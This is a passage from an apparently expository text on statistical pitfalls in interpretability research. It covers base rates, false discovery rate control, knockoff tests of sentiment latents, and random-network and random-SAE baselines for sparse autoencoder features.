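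*Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013) estimated from the p-values in published papers that well under half of findings were false. According to Scientific American's *Biomedical research*, Ioannidis objected that the five journals in the sample were unrepresentative, because their share of the least biased kinds of study was more than ten times that of the general literature. The evidence from genetics is more favourable to Ioannidis. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, cite a survey of 166 links between genes and diseases, each studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently.

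Geneticists later showed that findings can be reliable even when the base rate is low. Pollanen describes how they moved to a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16 million at a sensitivity of 0.8. With that ratio, the PPV is 99.4% even if only one variant in 100,000 is linked to a disease.

The base rate is the most contestable input. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called the 10% that Colquhoun used "wholly unrealistic", but admitted that they did not know the true value either. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, accept that most exploratory findings may be false but disagree with Ioannidis about what this implies. With a base rate of 5%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the PPV is only 49% even without bias, so a low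 PPV does not prove bad practice.

### When artefacts pass as often as real features

Ioannidis's genetic example has a fairly high likelihood ratio but a very low base rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) put more emphasis on the likelihood ratio. In *Phantom Evidence*, they argue that generative AI can produce convincing results whether or not the underlying claim is true. When this happens, the likelihood ratio approaches 1, and the share of convincing findings that are true falls toward the base rate.

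They illustrate this with attempts to reconstruct what a person is seeing from their brain activity. An image generator produces realistic pictures even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so realism would raise a base rate of 10% only to about 10.5%. A harder test is whether the reconstruction identifies the true picture among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the ratio is 90 and the PPV is 91% at the same base rate. The same output can therefore be almost worthless or strong evidence, depending on the test. These values are illustrative, and the example comes from their own field and earlier work.

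Trying many analyses and reporting the best can also push the likelihood ratio towards 1. If a spurious result looks convincing 2% of the time, a researcher who tries 20 independent analyses has a 33% chance of getting at least one convincing result. Pollanen shows that the ratio approaches 1 if researchers can try any number of analyses and never publish the failures. He thinks most fields stop well short of this limit, though searching still lowers their likelihood ratios.

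Pollanen's other way to get a ratio of 1 is confounding, where something other than the claimed cause produces the result. Collecting more data then makes a pass less informative. For example, the imaginary "April" latent from earlier is just as good in a network with random weights. Testing it on 100 times as many passages will not show that the network never learned it. The extra data will only make it pass more reliably, and *a* will approach 1.

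Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that processing data after recording them cannot add information about the target, so a more polished result is not stronger evidence. Similarly, a language model can write a fluent, specific label for a spurious latent, so fluency is not evidence that the label is correct.

### Which assumptions hold for feature discovery

Ioannidis's warning about large searches with little preselection applies to SAEs, which have many latents that are easy to examine. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that most latents found in such a search may be false positives unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

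Researchers also have plenty of freedom to change the analysis. The Boltz-1 study first compared stable and unstable latents, found no difference, and then changed how it selected latents. The paper discloses this and gives sensible reasons for the change, but without that disclosure, readers could not have allowed for the earlier attempt. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

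But a large number of candidates doesn't imply a low base rate. Ioannidis estimated that roughly ten gene variants were truly associated with schizophrenia, based on evidence about how the disease is inherited. Nobody has comparable evidence for an SAE, and its latents aren't arbitrary guesses, because they were trained to reconstruct the network's activations. In a dictionary with a million latents, most could be real or most could be spurious.

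The usual 5% false-positive rate does not apply here either. A significance threshold sets that rate by design if its assumptions hold, but an auto-interpretability score above 0.8 does not imply any particular false-positive rate a. Researchers have to measure a on nulls, which are systems built so that the claimed feature cannot be there.

Small samples are less of a problem than in medicine, because text is much easier to get than patients. Researchers can remove most chance errors by testing a latent on more passages, but systematic errors remain, and these tend to affect many latents at once. If a scoring model accepts any latent that tracks a single word, it may pass hundreds of them for the same reason, so those passes are not independent evidence.

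Ioannidis also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, but a latent can match its label to any degree. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, tested this assumption by simulating effects of every size and counting only those above a minimum as real. The PPV of the large clinical trial fell from 85% to 76% when effects followed a single bell curve, because many effects just below the minimum still passed the test. If many latents almost fit their labels, a test of them could likewise be less reliable than the simple formula predicts.

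Weak evidence can also be a reason for suspicion when a stronger test would be easy to run. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, compare a hypothesis to an animal known only from blurry photographs. Each new blurry photograph shows that people are still looking, which makes the lack of a clear one more suspicious. In their model, this suspicion can outweigh the support from the new evidence if interest varies widely between hypotheses and only successes become public. A much-studied latent whose only support is its top-activating texts may deserve similar suspicion, since ablating a latent is usually easy. The suspicion is justified only if researchers are likely to have tried the ablation and not reported a failure.

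Ioannidis noted that readers usually cannot find out how much searching preceded a published result. Feature discovery has a clear advantage over medicine here, because when researchers release a whole dictionary, anyone can draw latents from it at random and run the same test on them. The share that passes estimates πs + (1 − π)a, the denominator of the PPV formula, but is not enough to determine π. With s = 0.8, a pass rate of 12.5% could mean that 10% of the latents are real and a is 5%, or that none are real and a is 12.5%.

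## Estimating the share of real features from many tests at once

Suppose a researcher tests all 32,768 latents in a dictionary for a link to positive film reviews when no such link exists. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 1,638 latents will pass by chance, and about 33 will have p-values below 0.001. The researcher could publish the ten most striking, each with a small p-value and reviews selected to fit the supposed link.

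If a search on this scale gives every latent a p-value, the whole set of p-values can often provide an estimate of the base rate. The share of latents that pass is not enough alone to determine the base rate.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32,768 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000015. If the p-values are valid, the chance that any spurious latent passes is at most 5%, regardless of how the latents are correlated. The correction usually misses many of the real latents, because a modest association rarely produces such a small p-value.

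*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applied the correction to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The paper compared the model's 2,304 neurons with diagnosis categories in hospital emergency records. For each of four prediction tasks, it selected the neuron-diagnosis pair that scored best on two measures: how highly the neuron ranked among all neurons for that diagnosis, and how specific the neuron was to that diagnosis. After correction, the best pair was significant in two of the four tasks.

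In one of the other tasks, the chosen neuron had the strongest association with transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons, yet its corrected p-value was 1. Ranking first out of 2,304 gives a p-value of 1/2,304, and the correction multiplied this by more than 2,304, so even the top rank could not be significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance therefore depended on the specificity measure. They also acknowledge that their p-values assume independent scores, although neurons share layers and diagnoses overlap. The Bonferroni correction does not fix errors caused by this assumption.

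The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a less strict aim, which is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of spurious candidates among those reported. The researcher chooses a target q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last position j at which

p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ j × q / m

The procedure reports the j candidates with the smallest p-values, where j is the largest number that keeps the estimated false share at or below q. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) explain this estimate in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*. If all m candidates were spurious, about m × p of them would have p-values below p. Dividing that number by j, the number of candidates that actually fall below p, gives a cautious estimate of the false share.

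The threshold becomes more lenient when many candidates have low p-values. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests whether clusters of neurons are more important or coherent than random groups. With a 5% target for the false discovery rate, the cutoff was p = 0.025, so at least half of the tests must have passed.

An FDR of 10% is an average over repeated searches, so the share of spurious latents might be zero in one list and 30% in another. According to Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels*, the FDR guarantee holds for independent tests and for one form of positive dependence, but arbitrary dependence requires other methods. Latents can easily violate both conditions, for example when one tends to be inactive whenever another fires. The procedure also doesn't show that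 the candidates left off the list are spurious.

### How the p-values reveal the base rate

If a test's assumptions hold, the p-values of null latents (those without the tested association) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of real latents cluster near 0. Nearly all large p-values therefore come from nulls, and counting them shows roughly how many nulls there are. The statistician John Storey turned this into an estimate in 2002:

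null share = (number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ))

The cutoff λ is often 0.5. Suppose 4,500 of 10,000 latents have p-values above it. Half of the nulls should fall in that range, so there are about 9,000 nulls. The formula gives the share of nulls as 4,500 / (10,000 × 0.5) = 0.90, so the base rate of real features is 10%.

The following table shows one invented set of results that fits this example. A real researcher would see only the first two columns.

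| P-value | Latents | Null | Real | Share null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.006 | 681 | 54 | 627 | 8% |
| 0.006 to 0.007 | 19 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.007 to 0.05 | 550 | 387 | 163 | 70% |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 4,250 | 4,050 | 200 | 95% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 | 100% |

Of the latents tested, 1,250 (12.5%) have p-values below 0.05. The 9,000 nulls should account for 450 of these, leaving 800 of the 1,000 real latents. The researcher can therefore estimate the base rate (10%), the sensitivity (80%) and the positive predictive value (64%) without knowing which latents are real. If no latents were real, about 5,000 p-values would have been above 0.5.

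With a target of 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg selects the 700 latents with p-values up to 0.007, since 10,000 × 0.007 / 700 = 10%. The actual false share is 9%, slightly below the target, because the procedure calculates the expected number of false positives as if all 10,000 latents were null. The 9,300 latents it leaves out include 363 real ones, more than a third of all the real latents.

Storey's estimate has some error even when the p-values are valid. If the tests are independent, chance alone can move the estimated base rate in this example by up to about two percentage points either way, and correlation between tests can move it further. The estimate also tends to be too low, because some real latents have weak effects and large p-values. If 200 of the 1,000 real latents had p-values above 0.5, the estimated base rate would fall from 10% to 6%.

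The same idea works for any test score z in what statisticians call the two-groups model. It treats the observed scores as a mixture of scores from null and real candidates:

f(z) = (1 − π) f₀(z) + π f₁(z)

Here f₀ describes how often null candidates get each score, and f₁ does the same for real ones. The share of nulls among candidates with a particular score is the local false discovery rate:

lfdr(z) = (1 − π) f₀(z) / f(z)

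The local rate is the counterpart of 1 − PPV for an exact score. With p-values, f₀ is 1 everywhere, so the researcher needs only the null share and the density of the observed p-values. An even spread would put 10 latents between 0.006 and 0.007, but the table has 19, so the density there is 1.9. Dividing the null share, 0.90, by this density gives a local rate of 47%. A list with only 9% spurious latents can therefore end with latents that are about as likely to be spurious as real.

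Software often gives each candidate a q-value, the lowest FDR target at which it would make the list. Xiang and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading a q-value as the chance that this one finding is false. That reading makes people too confident, because the q-value also averages over all the stronger findings. They simulate 3,000 tests in which 150 effects are real and have z-scores centred on 2. About 14% of results with a z-score of 3 or more are false, compared with 26% of results at exactly 3.

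They also answer the objection that no probability applies to a given latent because it is either real or not. The local rate can be the share of nulls among the tested candidates near that latent's score. Like the base rate, that share depends on which candidates are pooled. Perets and Mannor allow for this by letting the null share vary among related hypotheses, and show that the ordinary estimate from pooled results is the average across those hypotheses.

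### When the null distribution is wrong

Storey's estimate and both corrections can fail if the p-values of null candidates are not evenly spread. Bradley Efron raised this problem in 2004. In large studies, the scores of null candidates often vary more than theory predicts, because of hidden confounders or dependence in the data.

*Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (Tian, Zhao and Sun, 2025) illustrates this with gene-expression data from 20 people. In theory, the z-scores of unaffected genes should follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the curve that fitted the data had a standard deviation of 1.33.

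This difference would produce many false positives in a dictionary with no real latents. About 14% of the latents would have p-values below 0.05, which is 4,600 out of 32,768 instead of the expected 1,638. About ten would pass the Bonferroni threshold, which is meant to limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Only 39% of the p-values would be above 0.5, so Storey's formula would give a null share of 0.78, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that 22% of the latents were real.

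Null scores for latents could be spread too widely because tokens from the same review are not independent. Treating 100,000 tokens from 1,000 reviews as 100,000 separate observations makes p-values far too small.

One remedy is to estimate the null distribution from the data, usually by fitting a bell curve to the middle of the scores. This assumes that most candidates are null. If thousands of latents have a weak but genuine association with sentiment, the fit will count them as null and the estimated base rate will be too low. Tian and colleagues add that null scores in practice often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and that small errors in the fitted curve can greatly distort the results.

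They propose giving every candidate its own null score instead. They split each candidate's repeated measurements into two halves and average each half. Any real effect remains in the sum of the two averages but cancels in their difference, leaving only noise. If the noise is symmetric, the difference behaves as the sum would if there were no effect. They acknowledge that the method does not remove shifts in the average score caused by dependence between candidates.

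### A knockoff test of sentiment latents

Knockoffs also give each candidate its own null. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same correlations with the other variables as the original, but no additional connection to the outcome. In the 2025 study *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar used knockoffs to look for latents that carry information about sentiment.

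He ran 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, through the small language model Pythia-70M. A public SAE for layer 3 gave him 32,768 latents. He kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method estimates how all the latents vary together, which requires more sentences than latents.

If X holds the activations of the 512 latents, centred on their averages, then this formula produces the copies:

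X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + ULᵀ, where LLᵀ = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents, and U is fresh Gaussian noise. S is a diagonal matrix that sets how far the copies may differ from the originals. The first term keeps part of each latent's value, adjusted for the other latents, and the second adds noise to replace what was removed.

The copies are computed without the labels, so they cannot contain any information about sentiment that the originals lack. For the test to be valid, swapping any set of latents with their copies must also leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged. If this holds, a latent that is irrelevant to sentiment is equally likely to look more or less important than its copy.

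Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. He compared the size of each latent's weight with that of its copy:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

Irrelevant latents should have positive and negative values of W equally often. The number of latents with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. For an FDR target of 0.1, the rule chooses the smallest t that satisfies

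(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. At most 11 latents therefore had W at or below −0.158, since 12/129 is just under 10% and 13/129 is just over.

W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. The latent with the highest value fired on 74% of inputs, and seven of the top ten fired on more than half. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* describes the most negative latents as misleading patterns that the method correctly rejected. But under the method's own assumptions, irrelevant latents will get negative values by chance, and the threshold relies on this.

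The study claims to be the first to apply these knockoffs to mechanistic interpretability. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, had already used them to find neurons that matter to an image classifier's predictions. Their outcome variable was the classifier's output, whereas people assigned the sentiment labels in SST-2.

### Whether a quarter of the latents are real

The 129 selected latents are 25% of the 512 tested. The results do not support the conclusion in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that about 25% of highly active latents encode information relevant to the task and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

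An FDR procedure limits errors among the selected latents but guarantees nothing about the rest. The study's figures suggest that some of the rest are real. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. Irrelevant latents should be split evenly between positive and negative, so the excess of 152 positives is a rough minimum for the number of relevant latents, or 30% of the pool. If the signs are independent, chance could move this excess by about 37 in either direction, so it is not strong evidence that more than 25% of the latents are relevant, but it is also no reason to treat the 383 unselected latents as noise.

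The test could also have missed relevant latents because of how the copies were made. Enkhbayar used the same value s along the whole diagonal of S, and s could not exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If some weighted sum of the 512 latents barely varies, s has to be very small, which makes each copy almost identical to its original. A relevant latent is then unlikely to score much higher than its copy.

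The choice of pool also limits the conclusion. The 512 latents are 1.6% of the dictionary, and Enkhbayar chose them for their high average activation. He did not use the sentiment labels to choose them, so the choice did not bias the test itself. But if none of the other latents carried information about sentiment, 129 real ones would be only 0.4% of the dictionary. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a latent that fires rarely, and only on scathing reviews, might not be in the pool.

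A more basic problem is that the Gaussian copies do not behave like SAE latents. One of the selected latents fired on 5.2% of inputs, was zero on the other 95% or so, and could never be negative. Its copy contains Gaussian noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. Exchanging the two therefore does change the joint distribution. The study's introduction claims control of the FDR without assuming normality. The general method provides this if the distribution of the latents is known, but copies based on a Gaussian approximation do not. The abstract does mention the approximation. How far the true FDR was from 10% is unknown, and the calculation from the signs of W has the same weakness.

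As further evidence, the study reports a 5.40-fold separation between selected and rejected latents, which is the average W of the selected latents (0.363) divided by the average absolute W of the rejected ones (0.067). Some separation was inevitable because the study selected latents by W. If W were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would still give a separation of about 2.

Enkhbayar also reports a standardized difference between the two groups (Cohen's d) of 1.79 and calls it large and meaningful. Selecting the top quarter of pure noise would produce a difference of about 2.7. To show that the selected latents stand out, Enkhbayar would have needed a measure not used to select them, such as how well they predict sentiment in new sentences. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to fit the classifier.

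Even a flawless version of this test would show only whether a latent adds information about sentiment beyond what the other latents carry. A latent that fires reliably on dates isn't noise, but it would probably be null here because it has nothing to do with sentiment. A latent that tracks sentiment can also be null if others carry the same information. Vu and colleagues explain that knockoffs are used to find the smallest set of neurons that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. If two latents both fire on the word "terrible", each adds nothing once the other is known. A latent that carries information about sentiment may still have no effect on Pythia-70M's output.

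Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed a test for additional information about sentiment, at a nominal false discovery rate of 10% that depends on a poor approximation. These 129 latents are a useful shortlist, but the count is not an estimate of how many SAE latents are real.

### Later tests on ablation and on model outputs

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, presented at a 2026 workshop, controlled the FDR for ablation instead of association. The test compares the model's output on the same prompt with and without a latent and expresses the evidence as an e-value, which is at most 1 on average if the latent is unnecessary. Researchers can update the e-value as they test more prompts and stop at any point without invalidating the test, because the e-value for an unnecessary latent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

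A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values then determines which latents to report. It remains valid however the latents depend on one another, but this protection makes the test demanding. With 89 candidates and a 5% target for the false discovery rate, reporting six latents requires each to have an e-value of at least about 297.

Khera tested 89 latents in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Khera's procedure selected six, and published interpretations of five of them fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs and recovered features in proportion to their causal effect. The 83 latents it did not select may therefore include some that have small effects.

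Gaussian knockoffs selected none of the same 89 latents. The two methods test different claims, so their results need not agree, and the threshold rule may also partly explain the empty list. Under the rule in Enkhbayar's study, the numerator is at least 1, so any nonempty list at a 5% target must contain at least 20 latents. If Khera used the same rule, knockoffs could not have selected only six latents, even if those six stood out clearly.

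In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% false discovery rate target on SAE latents from four language models. Across 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers, they tested whether each latent's activation helped predict the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They note that controlling selection errors this way does not test the effect of an intervention.

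The share of combinations they selected also depended heavily on the setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, they tested 396 latents and selected 24 combinations of a latent and a task, or about 0.6% of those possible. In Gemma-2-9B, they tested 648 latents and selected 481 combinations, or 6.7%. Part of this gap could come from differences in sensitivity rather than in the base rate, and researchers cannot separate the two using only the selected combinations. Storey's estimate requires the large p-values that a list of discoveries leaves out, so researchers would have to publish the p-value of every latent they tested.

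## Measuring false positives with random networks and random features

Researchers can measure the false-positive rate *a* by running their whole pipeline, from recording activations to scoring labels, on a system that cannot contain the claimed feature. Any candidate that passes there is a false positive, so the share that passes is an estimate of *a*.

Measuring false positives is easier with neural networks than with brains or patients, because a researcher can copy a network, replace its weights with random numbers and change nothing else. The copy is a valid null for claims about what the network learned, but not for claims that a latent carries information about the text, because the copy still receives real text and its latents can carry that information too.

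### From a dead salmon to a random BERT

The dead salmon in the 2009 study was a null in this sense, because every brain region that passed the test had to be a false positive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer, the analysis averages the activations over each sentence's tokens and finds the principal components, the directions along which the sentences differ most. Without correction for multiple testing, some components correlated with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05. The paper omits the correction to imitate the original salmon study, and describes these correlations as weak and unlikely to survive one.

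A linear probe on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance, and correcting for multiple testing would not remove that result. This is probably because a random BERT still gives each word its own vector. The average of those vectors retains some information about which words the sentence contains, and words like "terrible" and "wonderful" are enough for the probe to beat chance.

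*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study in which Julius Adebayo and others randomized an image classifier's weights. Some of their saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to the classifier, still looked plausible. Other studies from 2018 and 2019 found that probes could recover linguistic information from random embeddings with surprisingly high accuracy. A related check, called a control task, keeps the trained network but gives each word an arbitrary label. A probe that does well on a control task has memorized the labels, so memorization may also explain some of its accuracy on the real task.

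### A hypothesis test against random networks

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random copies, and then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the trained network passes at the 5% level if no more than four of them match or exceed its score. Twenty copies are enough for a test at this level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

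The paper tries this on three probes. For sentiment, it uses 1,000 IMDb sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers. But comparing the probes with guessing was the wrong way to test whether it had.

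For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already available from the identity of each word, and random layers preserve it. The difference in accuracy between the trained network and the random copies measures what training added.

The remaining probe uses a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies keep the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the network starts with for each token, and randomize only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the random copies. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have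 concluded that the layers produced location information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

Other nulls suit other claims. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Randomly rotating the activations preserves all the linearly readable information but mixes the neurons, so it is a natural null for a claim that a particular neuron is special. A partly trained checkpoint can show whether a feature was present before the network learned the behaviour that the feature supposedly explains.

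### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on the normal model and four altered versions.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
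| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Control | New random noise at every token | Trained |

The re-randomized weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace, so activations grow through the layers more realistically than in the step-0 model. The control is the strictest null because its noise changes each time a word occurs, so the network has no information about the text and no label based on the text should work.

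Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the labels and judged them by fuzzing, the highlighting test. The researchers reported the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge rates a correct example above an incorrect one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two networks. Heap and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with ten times as much training data and got the same pattern. Very small SAEs that they trained reconstructed the activations much worse but still received similar auto-interpretability scores.

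The overlap isn't universal. In the smallest Pythia model, the random versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models. They suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts in language have their own rare words. A concept such as "serendipitous" is easy to find in the input, whereas a fork in chess depends on the positions of several pieces and may not be rare.

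### How the latents in random networks differ

The examples in Heap and colleagues' appendix suggest why random networks do so well. One latent in an untrained network fired on the word "papers", and others in re-randomized networks fired on "small" and "tasks". Labels for latents that fire on a single word are easy to write and score. Labels can still be badly wrong. A latent in layer 20 of a fully re-randomized network fired on "Stark" in the town of Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the character Tony Stark, but the language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

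To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If qₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ qₜ log qₜ

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features, but in random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

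The control also had high entropy, so entropy is more informative about whether a latent is abstract when combined with the score. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor scores. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they fired on a variety of words but still fitted a single description.

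Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy is a rough proxy for abstractness. A latent that fires equally on "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" has an entropy of about 1.6 but is no more abstract than one that fires on "dog" alone. A latent that fires on "May" only when it means the month has an entropy of zero, although a network needs context to tell the month from the verb.

### Why random networks pass

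Random weights do not destroy the structure of the input. Suppose an activation is *x* = D*z*, where *z* lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix W produces

W*x* = (WD)*z*

The random layer leaves the same few features active at the same strengths, but in new directions. An SAE can therefore find them about as well after the layer as before it, as long as W does not make those directions too similar.

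Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU step. Before this step, data built from sparse features was much easier to reconstruct with a few active latents than random noise was. After the random network, the difference was much smaller, because the output was fairly sparse for both inputs. A random network may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in its input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

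So the latents in a random network are not necessarily mistakes. Heap and colleagues accept that preserving the input is a basic form of computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. Whether the "papers" latent is spurious depends on the claim made about it, as with the imaginary "April" latent.

Their conclusion concerns the average score, and they also say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. According to a second-hand summary in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, some SAE researchers accepted the results but attributed part of the similarity to how the labels were produced and scored. That objection is compatible with the paper's conclusion, since anyone who uses the same scoring method has the same problem.

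### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. This null concerns what SAE training contributes. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when the latent fires.
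- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. Training adjusts the activation threshold and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing how a normal SAE trains. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved.

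Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. To measure interpretability, they used 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels and scored them by detection on 100 passages per latent, half of which activated the latent. For sparse probing, they found the single latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified them.

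The causal editing test changes one fact about a subject and checks whether others stay the same. For example, it transfers some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The paper's abstract reports that its baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. The paper does not say which baseline scored 0.87, but its main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The other scores for the same type of SAE are less even.

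| SAE on Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches full training on everything. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing. Korznikov and colleagues tested for significance on Gemma and Llama-3-8B, with three training runs per SAE, and found full training significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the methods are equal. The gaps are often small, but saying the baselines "match" full training overstates the result.

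On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.75 on probing and 0.52 on editing, compared with 0.77 and 0.53 for full training. The similar editing scores are weak evidence about random features, because an edit that does nothing also scores about 0.5. It never changes the intended fact, but it never disturbs the others either. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, which is chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. Even the fully trained SAEs on Llama were barely better than this. The editing result for layer 12 of Gemma is stronger evidence, because scores of 0.72 and 0.73 require edits that work.

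### How random the baselines are

The frozen decoder has random directions, but the encoder is still trained. Probing and auto-interpretability scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A latent in this SAE could therefore learn to detect measurements perfectly while its decoder direction remained meaningless. A good score would correctly indicate that the latent detects measurements, but it would be a false positive if used as evidence that the direction represents them.

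The frozen encoder is the better null for labels, and it scores lower, with about 30% of its latents above 0.7 for interpretability. That is still a lot for randomly chosen activation patterns. Because the underlying Gemma model is trained, some random directions will align with real differences between texts, particularly when there are tens of thousands of directions. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point about probing, where a researcher picks the best latent from a very large dictionary.

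The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Let *r* be a latent's starting direction and *f* the direction of a true feature, both of length 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training could move the latent to

d = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*

This direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, as the rule requires, and 0.6 to the feature. A similarity of 0.6 is not a close match, but it is about 30 times the typical similarity between random directions. The latent could therefore contain a substantial part of a feature that it did not contain at the start.

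Korznikov and colleagues argue that such alignment is practically impossible. They calculate that the probability that a given feature has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation does not rule out weaker matches, such as a similarity of 0.6.

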